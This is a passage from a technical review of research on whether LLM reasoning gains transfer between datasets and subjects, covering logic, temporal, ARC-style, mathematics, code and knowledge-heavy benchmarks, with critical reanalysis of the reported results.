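| LogiQA2 | Logical structure | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of 14 fields | 51.4% | 51.5% |

The MMLU-Pro result fits the prediction. The thinking models corrected themselves in 44.5% of their answers, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary models, so self-correction carried over to a knowledge-heavy test. But the thinking models used the right facts or framework about as often as the ordinary models (53.4% and 54.4%) and were no more accurate.

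The other results fit less well. Thinking models did worse on LogiQA2, which needs little outside knowledge. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that this test rewards quick recognition of an argument's form. Among models that also process images, thinking models scored 59.2% on MMMU, a knowledge-heavy test, compared with 52.4% for non-thinking models. The amount of knowledge a test requires is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of whether thinking models will do better.

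The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models differ in other parts of their training and some have no matching counterpart. The labels may also be biased, because GPT-4o assigned them after seeing the correct answer and may have been more likely to find a knowledge gap when a model's answer was wrong.

### Separate scores for knowledge and reasoning

Some researchers try to score knowledge and reasoning separately. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) averages a model's results on 10 test settings for a knowledge score and on 20 others, including GSM8K and AIME, for a reasoning score. This method is simple, but a test labelled as reasoning can still require knowledge, as the frog problem shows.

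*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the individual steps of a solution instead. Its Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks, according to GPT-4o. Its Info Gain measures how much each step, on average, makes the correct answer more predictable to a separate language model. The researchers fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters on the same medical solutions. One was Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on solutions from R1, mainly in mathematics and code. These are the averages over five medical tests:

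| Starting model | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Info Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 63.4 | 2.35 |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 38.1% | 56.5 | 2.25 |

The earlier reasoning training evidently gave the distilled model no advantage in medicine, and its larger deficit was in knowledge. But distillation may not have caused that deficit, because DeepSeek built the model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version already trained much more on mathematics. The two models probably differed in medical knowledge before DeepSeek's training began.

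Info Gain is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. It averages the fall in perplexity (unpredictability) from each step to the next, so the intermediate values cancel:

Info Gain = (perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last step) / number of steps

A solution that takes twice as many steps to reach the same end gets half the Info Gain. Longer solutions could explain why, in the paper's mathematics tests, SFT raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.9% while Info Gain fell from 0.13 to 0.09. The paper gives no Knowledge Index for mathematics, so its results don't allow a direct comparison of how much knowledge matters in the two subjects.

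In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built 144 pairs of science problems that require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the second is to find the acidity of a solution. For both, the model has to recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate. They compared five reasoning models, or models with reasoning turned on, with ordinary counterparts.

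Reasoning produced a gain on at least one problem in 69 cases, each consisting of one problem pair and one model comparison. In 63 of them (91%), the gain appeared on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute these gains to knowledge, arguing that better reasoning should have helped with both. They acknowledge that 91% is an upper bound, and it is probably a very loose one. The 69 cases contain 75 gains on individual problems, about 5% of the 1,440 possible. If those gains had fallen at random, only about two cases would have shown a gain on both problems, and about 97% of the cases with any gain would have counted as "knowledge-dependent". Occasional arithmetic slips could therefore produce much the same result. A gain on both problems is also impossible if the ordinary model already solved one of them.

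### What would show that knowledge is the bottleneck

The most direct test is to give both the base model and the fine-tuned model the facts they need for dataset B. If the fine-tuned model's advantage is small without the facts and large with them, as in the invented table above, the procedure transferred, but missing knowledge limited its effect on the scores. If both models improve equally, knowledge was limiting their scores, but fine-tuning on A added nothing to the procedure. If neither improves, the difficulty is probably in the reasoning.

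The supplied facts must be complete without stating the answer. Another control should add the same amount of true but irrelevant text, to check that the facts themselves cause the improvement. Asking for each fact separately is a weaker test, because the model may recall a fact in one format but not in another.

A model that does better when given the facts may have lacked them or merely failed to recall them. To tell which, researchers can fine-tune it on questions in B's format about other subjects, as Vasudeva and colleagues did. If accuracy rises on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, the model had probably stored the facts already. If it rises only after training on the facts themselves, they were probably missing.

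Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with recent news, described earlier, comes close to such a test because the events took place after the model's original training data ended. Training on the news and training on multi-step questions each raised accuracy, whether or not the model also received the other training, so gaps in both knowledge and reasoning were limiting the model's score.

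## Transfer between datasets meant to test the same skill

If fine-tuning improves a general reasoning skill, training on one dataset should raise scores on other datasets that test the same skill. Formal logic is good for testing this because its rules never change and each question can supply all the facts needed to answer it. If it does, missing knowledge can't explain a failure on the second dataset.

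### Early tests on logic datasets

*Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Pirozelli, José and colleagues, 2023) compared four datasets that test whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. People wrote FOLIO's arguments, a program generated SimpleLogic's, and LogicNLI and RuleTaker used templates that people then edited. The paper tested 21 encoder-only models, which read a whole text and choose a label instead of writing an answer. After fine-tuning, most of them scored above 95% on RuleTaker and above 90% on SimpleLogic.

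The transfer test used copies of one of these models, RoBERTa-large, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The datasets have different labels (FOLIO, for example, allows "unknown"), so Pirozelli and colleagues replaced each copy's final layer with a new classifier. They trained the classifier on the target dataset and left the rest of the model unchanged. A high score would mean that fine-tuning on the original dataset had given the model something useful for the target dataset.

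| RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained only) | 32.9% | 25.5% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| LogicNLI | 36.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| RuleTaker | 40.3% | 36.0% | 99.4% | 62.9% |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9% | 25.4% | 51.0% | 92.4% |

Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models learned mostly statistical features of each dataset and little or no general logic. This fits the results for SimpleLogic, which neither helped with the other datasets nor benefited from them, although its logic is the simplest. The conclusion is too strong for LogicNLI and RuleTaker, since training on LogicNLI raised the RuleTaker score by 19 points and training on RuleTaker raised the LogicNLI score by 10. Length may also have limited transfer to and from SimpleLogic. Its arguments average 467 words, and RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, so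 the ends of many arguments were probably cut off.

*Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) reported the more encouraging result that training on a few forms of argument generalised to others. *ALERT* (2022) examined whether fine-tuned models apply reasoning skills from pretraining or have memorised their training data. A model can instead do well by learning a shortcut that works on new questions from the same source.

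### Two samples of the same problems

SimpleLogic comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). A typical problem might give the facts that Alice is kind and tall, and the rules that anyone kind and tall is happy and anyone happy is brave. The model must decide whether it follows that Alice is brave, which takes two steps in this case. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer.

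Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT is large enough to solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to ten steps, by working out a set of weights that solves them. If a trained BERT fails on one of these problems, the cause must therefore be what it learned.

They then generated problems in two ways. The facts-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out whether the conclusion follows. The labels-first method decides in advance which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules that agree. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. They made 560,000 problems with each method, with equal numbers for each reasoning length from zero to six steps, and trained a separate BERT model on each set.

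| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Facts first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Facts first | Labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Facts first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Each model did very well on new problems from its own generator and much worse on long problems from the other. Some of what the facts-first model learned carried over to short chains of reasoning, but the labels-first model failed even on many one-step problems. Training on both sets did not fix this, as the resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture but only 55.2% on a variant of the labels-first set with more alternative proofs.

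One shortcut was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely its conclusion is to follow. In the facts-first set, the answer was "true" for half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. The strength of this relationship differs between sets. If, for example, the answer to long problems were "true" 90% of the time in one set and 60% in another, a model that always answered "true" to them would score 90% on the first set's long problems and 60% on the second's without using any logic.

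To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the facts-first set so that, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the rebalanced set, so it had been relying on the count. A new model trained on the rebalanced set scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

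Much of the gap remained, probably because many other shortcuts exist. Among facts-first problems with 15 facts, 91% of the answers are "true". The share rises to 99% when the problem also has 58 rules of a certain average length. Balancing just that group would require generating at least 56 times as many problems, so removing every shortcut from the training data is impractical.

A held-out test from the same generator can't reveal such a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. BERT is much weaker than current models and had to answer without writing out steps, so its failure rates are out of date. But any model that learns from examples can pick up a pattern that holds only in those examples.

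### Six models and two tests of time

In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used modern language models to look for transfer between datasets meant to test the same skill. Researchers often divide reasoning about time into arithmetic, such as adding durations or converting time zones, and semantics, such as working out which event came first. Two benchmarks, TRAM and Test of Time (ToT), contain both kinds of question. ToT's questions were already labelled by kind, and Abbood and colleagues sorted TRAM's subtasks into the same two kinds using an earlier classification.

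The researchers used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They first tried SFT on a larger model's solutions, but this was unsuccessful, so they switched to RL. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of the four datasets for 400 steps. The table gives the transfer gain in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

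| Trained on | TRAM arithmetic | TRAM semantics | ToT arithmetic | ToT semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM semantics | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| ToT arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| ToT semantics | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

Every model improved on the dataset it trained on, with average gains of 6.8 to 23.1 points. On the other benchmark, average changes ranged from −3.2 to +1.1 points on questions for the same skill and from −2.9 to +0.9 points on questions for the other skill, so sharing a skill label made almost no difference. Gains of about a point are also too small to be good evidence of transfer, since the ToT arithmetic test has only 462 questions.

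Transfer looked stronger in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Training it on TRAM arithmetic raised its score on that test by 3.9 points and its ToT arithmetic score by 3.7. However, this was a single run, and 3.7 points is only about 17 questions. Training on TRAM semantics raised the TRAM arithmetic score by 2.7 points but the ToT semantics score by only 1.9, so the gains did not consistently follow the skill labels.

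Abbood and colleagues also reversed the reward, giving the six smaller models the highest reward for a wrong answer in the correct format. Training on ToT arithmetic with this reward lowered the score on that test by 26 points, on ToT semantics by 12 and on TRAM arithmetic by 10. These losses spread more widely than the gains from ordinary training. This may be because a model can learn a general habit of answering wrongly, while no equally simple habit would make its answers right.

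### A gain that came from formatting

In the table's one large gain outside the diagonal, training on TRAM arithmetic raised scores on TRAM semantics by 11.1 points on average. The median gain was only 1.9 points, so a few models with very large gains account for most of the average.

The weakest model initially scored 10% on TRAM semantics, although random guessing should score about 25% because the questions are multiple choice with at most four options. The score was so low because the automatic grader accepted only answers given in a set format, "The final answer is" followed by the letter in brackets. A model that chose the right letter 60% of the time but used that format in only one answer out of six would score 10%. Training it to use the format every time would raise its score to 60% without improving its reasoning.

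Abbood and colleagues read the models' responses and found that formatting explained most of the transfer within TRAM. Both halves of TRAM use the same prompt template and answer letters, so learning the format on one half also helped on the other. The halves of ToT require different answer formats, and training on one raised the score on the other by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

Formatting probably also inflated the gains on the trained datasets. The median gains on TRAM's own tests were 14.7 points for arithmetic and 5.0 for semantics, well below the averages of 23.1 and 15.2. By median, training raised scores by 5.0 to 14.7 points on the trained dataset and changed them by −2.3 to +1.7 points on the other dataset for the same skill. The medians still show a clear lack of transfer, but a smaller contrast than the averages do. Reporting how many answers the grader could not read before and after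 training would make such results easier to interpret.

### What the temporal questions demand

The two benchmarks may not test the same skills. Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. In ToT, 679 of the semantic questions scored at least 3 for quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 of the arithmetic ones. Some semantic questions ask how long a relationship lasted or how many events fell within a period, so they require calculation despite their label.

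Of the 8,530 training questions in a wider collection of temporal datasets, only 15 depended on quantitative reasoning more than on anything else, and only one depended most on logical reasoning. Most questions needed little of either, so better reasoning had limited room to raise the scores. Knowledge of how time usually works, such as how long a meal takes, could matter more.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Abbood and colleagues trained the models on temporal questions chosen for their quantitative or logical demands, then measured how well accuracy held up as questions required more of each ability or type of knowledge. The average improvement was greater for everyday knowledge, social science and reading comprehension than for quantitative or logical reasoning. In the other, they trained the models on 428 non-temporal questions that required a lot of reasoning.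 The models' measured reasoning improved, but their average accuracy on temporal questions fell by only 0.06 points.

The second experiment is more convincing because its outcome is the share of temporal questions answered correctly, while the first depends on ratings that differed between two models. GPT-4o rated the demand for everyday knowledge at 1.96 on average, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated it at 0.36. With Gemini's ratings, knowledge still improved more than reasoning, but social science usually improved the most.

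The improvements in everyday knowledge also came mostly from the two Llama models, which had the lowest scores before training. A right-or-wrong reward contains no explanation of the facts, so these models probably learned to use or present knowledge they already had. The results are therefore better evidence of what the questions require than of what RL taught.

### The same puzzle on a larger grid

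A failed transfer is easier to interpret when both datasets are known to require the same rule. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in the style of ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study used programs that can each generate many puzzles with the same rule but different colours, positions and grid sizes.

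Three small models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on 50 puzzles for each of 123 rules. One copy of each model was trained on grids of up to 15 × 15 cells, and another on larger grids. Both copies were then tested on new puzzles in both size ranges.

| Model | Trained on | Small grids | Large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Small grids | 68.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Large grids | 51.4% | 65.0% |
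| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Small grids | 53.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Large grids | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma, 2B | Small grids | 64.4% | 5.9% |
| T5Gemma, 2B | Large grids | 45.0% | 33.9% |

Large grids are harder than small ones because an answer counts only if every cell is correct. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time will complete a 10 × 10 grid about 90% of the time and a 20 × 20 grid only about 67% of the time. This may explain why T5Gemma seems to be an exception, doing better on small grids than on large ones after training on large ones.

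Comparing models on the same test removes this difference in difficulty. On large grids, models trained on small grids scored 28 to 41 points lower than those trained on large ones. On small grids, models trained on large grids scored 17 to 19 points lower than those trained on small ones. By this comparison, training on large grids carried over better to small grids than the reverse for all three models, so T5Gemma is no longer an exception. Nishat and colleagues suggest that the length of the text representing a large grid may be partly responsible, but their experiment can't separate this from other causes.

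The models also had to write out each grid, so their accuracy may understate how much they learned about the rule. In a separate experiment, the second Qwen model's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 59.0% when it was trained to write a Python program that carries out the change instead of writing the finished grid.

Original ARC puzzles were much harder for these models. Qwen3-1.7B scored up to 54.4% on new puzzles with familiar rules, but at most 3.5% on the original ARC evaluation set, compared with 0.5% before fine-tuning. The original set differs in both rules and difficulty. Nishat and colleagues tested several stages of training and reported the best score, so the 3-point gain is probably an overestimate. They also caution that poor transfer does not prove that the models lack abstract reasoning.

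### From symbolic puzzles to ordinary language

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, report wider gains from training on puzzles without any real-world content. They used a different puzzle for each of three kinds of reasoning:

- Deduction puzzles ask for truth values that satisfy a logical formula.
- Induction puzzles ask for the next number in a sequence.
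- Abduction puzzles ask which conditions would make a given conclusion true.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on puzzle solutions written by larger Llama and Qwen models. They trained on each kind of puzzle separately and on a mixture, using four training methods, which gave 64 fine-tuned models. They tested all 64 on five datasets in ordinary language. A language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, so formatting should matter less here than it did in TRAM.

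The paper emphasises gains of up to 14.6 points, a figure from one model on one test. Average accuracy over the five tests rose for 30 of the 64 models and fell for the other 34. The best average gain was 3.8 points for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen. The most consistent results came from copying parts of Qwen's network and training only the added copies and the component that chooses between them. Seven of the eight models trained this way improved, though by no more than 2.6 points.

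In the full results, FOLIO offers a more direct test of same-skill transfer because it requires deduction. Deduction training raised the FOLIO score in 14 of 16 cases, by up to 5.9 points, while induction training raised it in nine and abduction training in eight. This suggests that some deductive skill carried over from formulas to English. The evidence is modest because FOLIO has only about 200 publicly available test questions, so a gain of 5.9 points represents about 12 questions.

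By contrast, abduction training raised scores on True Detective, a dataset that asks the model to find the best explanation of a mystery, in only two of 16 cases. Failure to learn the abduction puzzles can't fully explain this. Training with solutions from the Qwen teacher raised Llama's accuracy on the puzzles from 1.7% to between 35% and 43%, but its True Detective score fell with all four training methods. Working backwards through formulas may have little in common with solving a detective story, even though researchers call both abduction.

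### What a failed transfer can mean

When training on one dataset does not improve performance on another, the model may have learned no general skill, the two datasets may not share one, or the training may have been too short. Any of these can lead to the same score in a transfer matrix, but other evidence can distinguish them.

In SimpleLogic, both sets of problems require the same procedure, so a difference in skills can't explain the failure. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because each model trained on its data for 20 passes and solved nearly all the new problems from its own generator. BERT had evidently learned something that worked well on problems from one generator but was not a general method for solving SimpleLogic problems.

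The temporal results are more ambiguous. The ratings suggest that the datasets' labels do not identify shared skills, which would make poor transfer unsurprising. But scores on ToT's own tests rose by only about 7 points on average. If a third of such a gain had carried over, as in the earlier A/B example, TRAM scores would have risen by about 2 points, which chance could easily hide. Longer training might produce a larger effect, and Qwen3-32B's results do not rule out more transfer in larger models.

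A researcher can test whether two datasets share a skill by changing one property of the questions at a time, as the grid experiment did with size. If training carries over when only the wording changes but not when the problems also get longer, the datasets probably share a skill that the model can't yet apply over longer chains of reasoning. If training doesn't carry over even to reworded versions of the training problems, the model probably never learned the skill in a general form.

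## Transfer from one subject to another after reinforcement learning

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, ran one of the widest tests of whether RL on one subject improves performance on others. They compared 18 published RL-trained models with the models they started from, then trained three models themselves, each on a single subject.

### Eighteen published models

The comparison used 16 tests: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five that Hu and colleagues call knowledge-intensive. Those five cover medicine (PubMedQA and MedQA), law (LegalBench), finance (FinBench) and checking statements against tables (TabFact). For each model, a test counted as "inside" if its subject appeared in the model's RL data and as "outside" if it did not. The results on several tests then went into one weighted gain:

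gain = sum of N × R × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / sum of N × R

N is the number of questions in a test, and R is the number of times the model was run on it, which was 16 for the small AIME and AMC tests and 1 for the rest. Large tests have the most influence on this average. If a model gains 10 points on a 1,000-question test and loses 10 on a 100-question test, with one run on each, its weighted gain is 8.2 points.

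The paper also reports an odds ratio. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and a score of 60% has odds of 1.5. Going from 50% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 1.5, and any ratio below 1 means a decline. The same gain in percentage points produces a larger odds ratio near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 55% raises them by about a fifth.

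On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in other subjects. The medians were a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 2.5. Only 10 of the 18 models improved in their training subjects, and 12 declined in other subjects. Two models built on Qwen2.5-Coder gained 30.12 and 25.01 points in their training subjects, and without them the average gain disappears. A model that has barely improved in its own subject has little to transfer, so these averages are weaker evidence against transfer than they first appear.

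Training on either mathematics or programming seemed to improve performance in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming, and models trained only on code gained 9.49 in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. Much of the 15.44-point gain came from one model, whose GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. On the knowledge-intensive tests, the scores of models trained on either subject or both fell by an average of 0.27 points.

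In the reverse direction, Hu and colleagues report that models trained on knowledge-heavy data gained 21.40 points in mathematics and 12.16 in programming. The training subject probably did not cause these gains. Of the four models whose listed RL data was in neither mathematics nor code, one rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME, which is so large a gain that other training in mathematics probably contributed. The two finance models did worse on three of the four mathematics tests.

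### A gain of 30 points and a loss of 23

The most extreme result came from Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder 7B, which learned by generating and solving its own programming tasks. It gained 30.12 points in programming and lost 23.31 elsewhere. Because it used almost no outside data, Hu and colleagues argue that RL itself causes the narrowness, rather than overfitting to a large dataset.

The scores on individual tests suggest a more ordinary cause, which is that RL improved the format of the answers. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 67.3%. The larger model could almost certainly write simple programs too, so its answers were probably in a form the grader couldn't use. RL raised its score to 76.8%, and much of that gain may come from better formatting, as it did for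 the weakest model on TRAM.

The loss comes mainly from one test. The model improved on six of its nine outside tests, including all four in mathematics, but its LegalBench score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, and LegalBench is large enough to outweigh the gains. Many LegalBench questions have only two possible answers, so guessing should score higher than 17.5%. The model may have stopped giving the short answers that the grader expected, but we would need to read its responses to distinguish this from a real loss of legal reasoning. The size of the LegalBench drop is also uncertain, since an appendix to the paper gives it as 38.80 points rather than 44.2.

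Skywork-o1, which was trained on mathematics and code, shows the same pattern outside those subjects. Its score fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where every statement is either true or false.

### One small model trained on three subjects

The published models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 knowledge-heavy questions, using the same RL settings for each. These are some of the results:

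| Test | Before RL | Mathematics RL | Code RL | Knowledge RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| GSM8K | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| MedQA | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| LegalBench | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

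No copy made a statistically significant overall gain outside its subject, and the mathematics and code copies declined significantly there. But the mathematics copy improved on six of the seven programming tests, and its overall loss of 1.81 points outside mathematics came almost entirely from FinBench and MedQA. The knowledge copy improved on all four mathematics tests, by 0.5 to 4.4 points, but got worse overall on the knowledge-intensive tests. Its average reward on its training questions rose by 71%, so it had learned from them.

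All three copies scored lower on FinBench after training, whatever they trained on. The cause is more likely something the three runs had in common, such as a change in how the model writes its answers, than a mismatch between subjects. The low MedQA scores are probably due to gaps in the model's factual knowledge, which could have hidden any improvement in reasoning.

### Structured and unstructured reasoning

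Hu and colleagues explain their results by dividing reasoning into two kinds. Structured reasoning, which they associate with mathematics and code, follows definite logical steps in a precise notation. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps and requires judgement, background knowledge and the ability to handle ambiguity, as when a lawyer weighs conflicting statements. They argue that training on one structured subject helps with another but not with unstructured ones, and that unstructured reasoning is broader and includes much of what structured reasoning needs.

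To test the division, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 questions and GPT-4o label each step of its solutions as, for example, planning, calculating or checking. They then compared how often each type of step occurred in each subject, using a measure called the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

divergence = sum over step types of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the shares of a given step type in the two subjects. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tests, and 0.69 between code and those tests.

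These figures support the similarity of mathematics and code, but not a clear division into two kinds. Mathematics is much closer to the knowledge-intensive tests than code is, so on this measure it should transfer to them better. The labels also don't distinguish steps by their content, so calculating a dose and calculating an area both count as carrying out a step. The knowledge-intensive tests require different facts and answer formats from the others, and either difference could prevent transfer even if the reasoning were the same.

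### Whether room for transfer was used up

Fourteen of the 18 published models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and at least seven started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as did the three copies in the controlled experiment. These models may already have learned from R1's solutions whatever general habits RL on mathematics can teach, such as checking a result. If so, RL would add few new habits that could transfer to other subjects.

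Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different RL algorithm, for twice as long, and from a model that had not been distilled from R1.

| Mathematics RL | Gain in mathematics | Gain outside |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| Another algorithm (DAPO) | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Two passes through the data | +4.72 | −1.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as starting model | +6.47 | +1.41 |

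They infer from the gap between the two columns, which is always about 5 or 6 points, that generalisation stays weak in every case. But the transfer gain is the second column alone. The Llama model's improvement outside mathematics was statistically significant. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5% while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%, and mathematical reasoning alone can hardly explain these changes.

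Comparing the longer run with the main run gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. At about the end of its first pass, the longer run had gained 4.53 points in mathematics and lost 0.92 outside it. Both results were about a point better than the main run's at a similar stage. The paper's significance tests account for the limited number of questions but not for this variation. The version of *Breaking Barriers* accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes cautiously that gains transfer inconsistently and can vanish where the reasoning differs.

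*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same distilled model and found that RL on mathematics alone significantly improved programming too. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found the same with stronger starting models. A model that has already had reasoning training can therefore still improve at programming through RL on mathematics, but these results don't show whether the same is true of law or medicine.

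### Mathematics and code in other experiments

In *Magistral* (2025), the AI company Mistral tested transfer between mathematics and code in both directions with a 24-billion-parameter model. RL on mathematics alone raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 22.7% to 38.3%, while RL on code raised it to 42.7%. Mathematics training therefore produced 78% of the gain from training on code. RL on code raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 32.2% to 49.7%, or 58% of the gain from training on mathematics. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) also reports that training on mathematics generalised better than training on code.

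Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found less favorable transfer from mathematics to programming in Qwen2.5-7B. RL on a general mathematics collection raised its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its MBPP score from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests involve writing short Python programs, so a change in programming ability should not move the scores so far in opposite directions.

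The prompt template, the standard text placed around each question, may be responsible. Li and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles and tested it on MBPP with three templates. The same model scored 3.0%, 51.8% and 64.4%. An instruction-tuned version scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the template used in training and 1.8% with Qwen's own template. Differences this large could obscure almost any transfer gain reported in this section.

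### Subjects that benefit and subjects that don't

Whether training transfers seems to depend more on the subject tested than on the subject taught. In the six-subject experiment described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics, code and science scores rose after RL on other subjects, while improving on logic, simulation and table questions required training on those subjects. The pattern was similar in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science well, so RL on almost any subject could draw out those skills, whereas the model had more to learn during RL for the other three. This explanation fits the controlled pretraining experiments, but how much of each subject Qwen saw in pretraining is a guess.

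*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) found the same asymmetry in Qwen3-4B-Base. RL on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised MATH500 by 18 to 26 points. On a logic test, direct training raised the score from 21% to 98%, while training on other subjects left it between 26% and 33%. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that logic training can still help with some other tasks, with gains of 13.3 points on pattern-recognition tasks and 9.1 on graph problems.

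The large gains in mathematics may partly reflect low starting scores. Yang and colleagues recorded about 40% on MATH500 at the start of training and 58% to 66% at the end, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured 71.6% for the same model without further training. On GPQA, a four-choice test, Yang and colleagues' starting scores were about 8% to 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests the same formatting problem as on TRAM, and training on any subject could help to fix it.

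To check for this problem, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 ordinary chat requests. Another model scored the chat responses by predicted human preference, without access to correct answers.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% |
| Chat | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% |

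Chat training cut reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, while formatting errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that chat training improved the mathematical reasoning itself. It also suggests that much of the improvement does not depend on the content of mathematics problems, since chat requests worked nearly as well as those problems did. The GPQA results are less certain, because the difference between 43.4% and 49.0% is only 11 questions.

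### The same training with opposite effects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two models received the same RL on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' study comparing RL with SFT. Outside mathematics, the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
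| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Tool use | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1% → 37.0% | 39.2% → 38.7% |

Gemma learned little mathematics from the training, so its results are a poor test of whether mathematical gains transfer. HEAD-QA is useful because formatting couldn't affect the scores, since the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers instead of reading a written response. The medical scores moved by less than a point. But the model doesn't write a chain of thought under this method, so the results can't show whether improved written reasoning would have helped.

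Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain such differences with a simplified model in which an LLM first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to problems that look similar to the model. In the limiting case, it uses only the favoured strategies on the new problem, in their original proportions:

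new chance of a suitable strategy = original probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable / original probability of all favoured strategies

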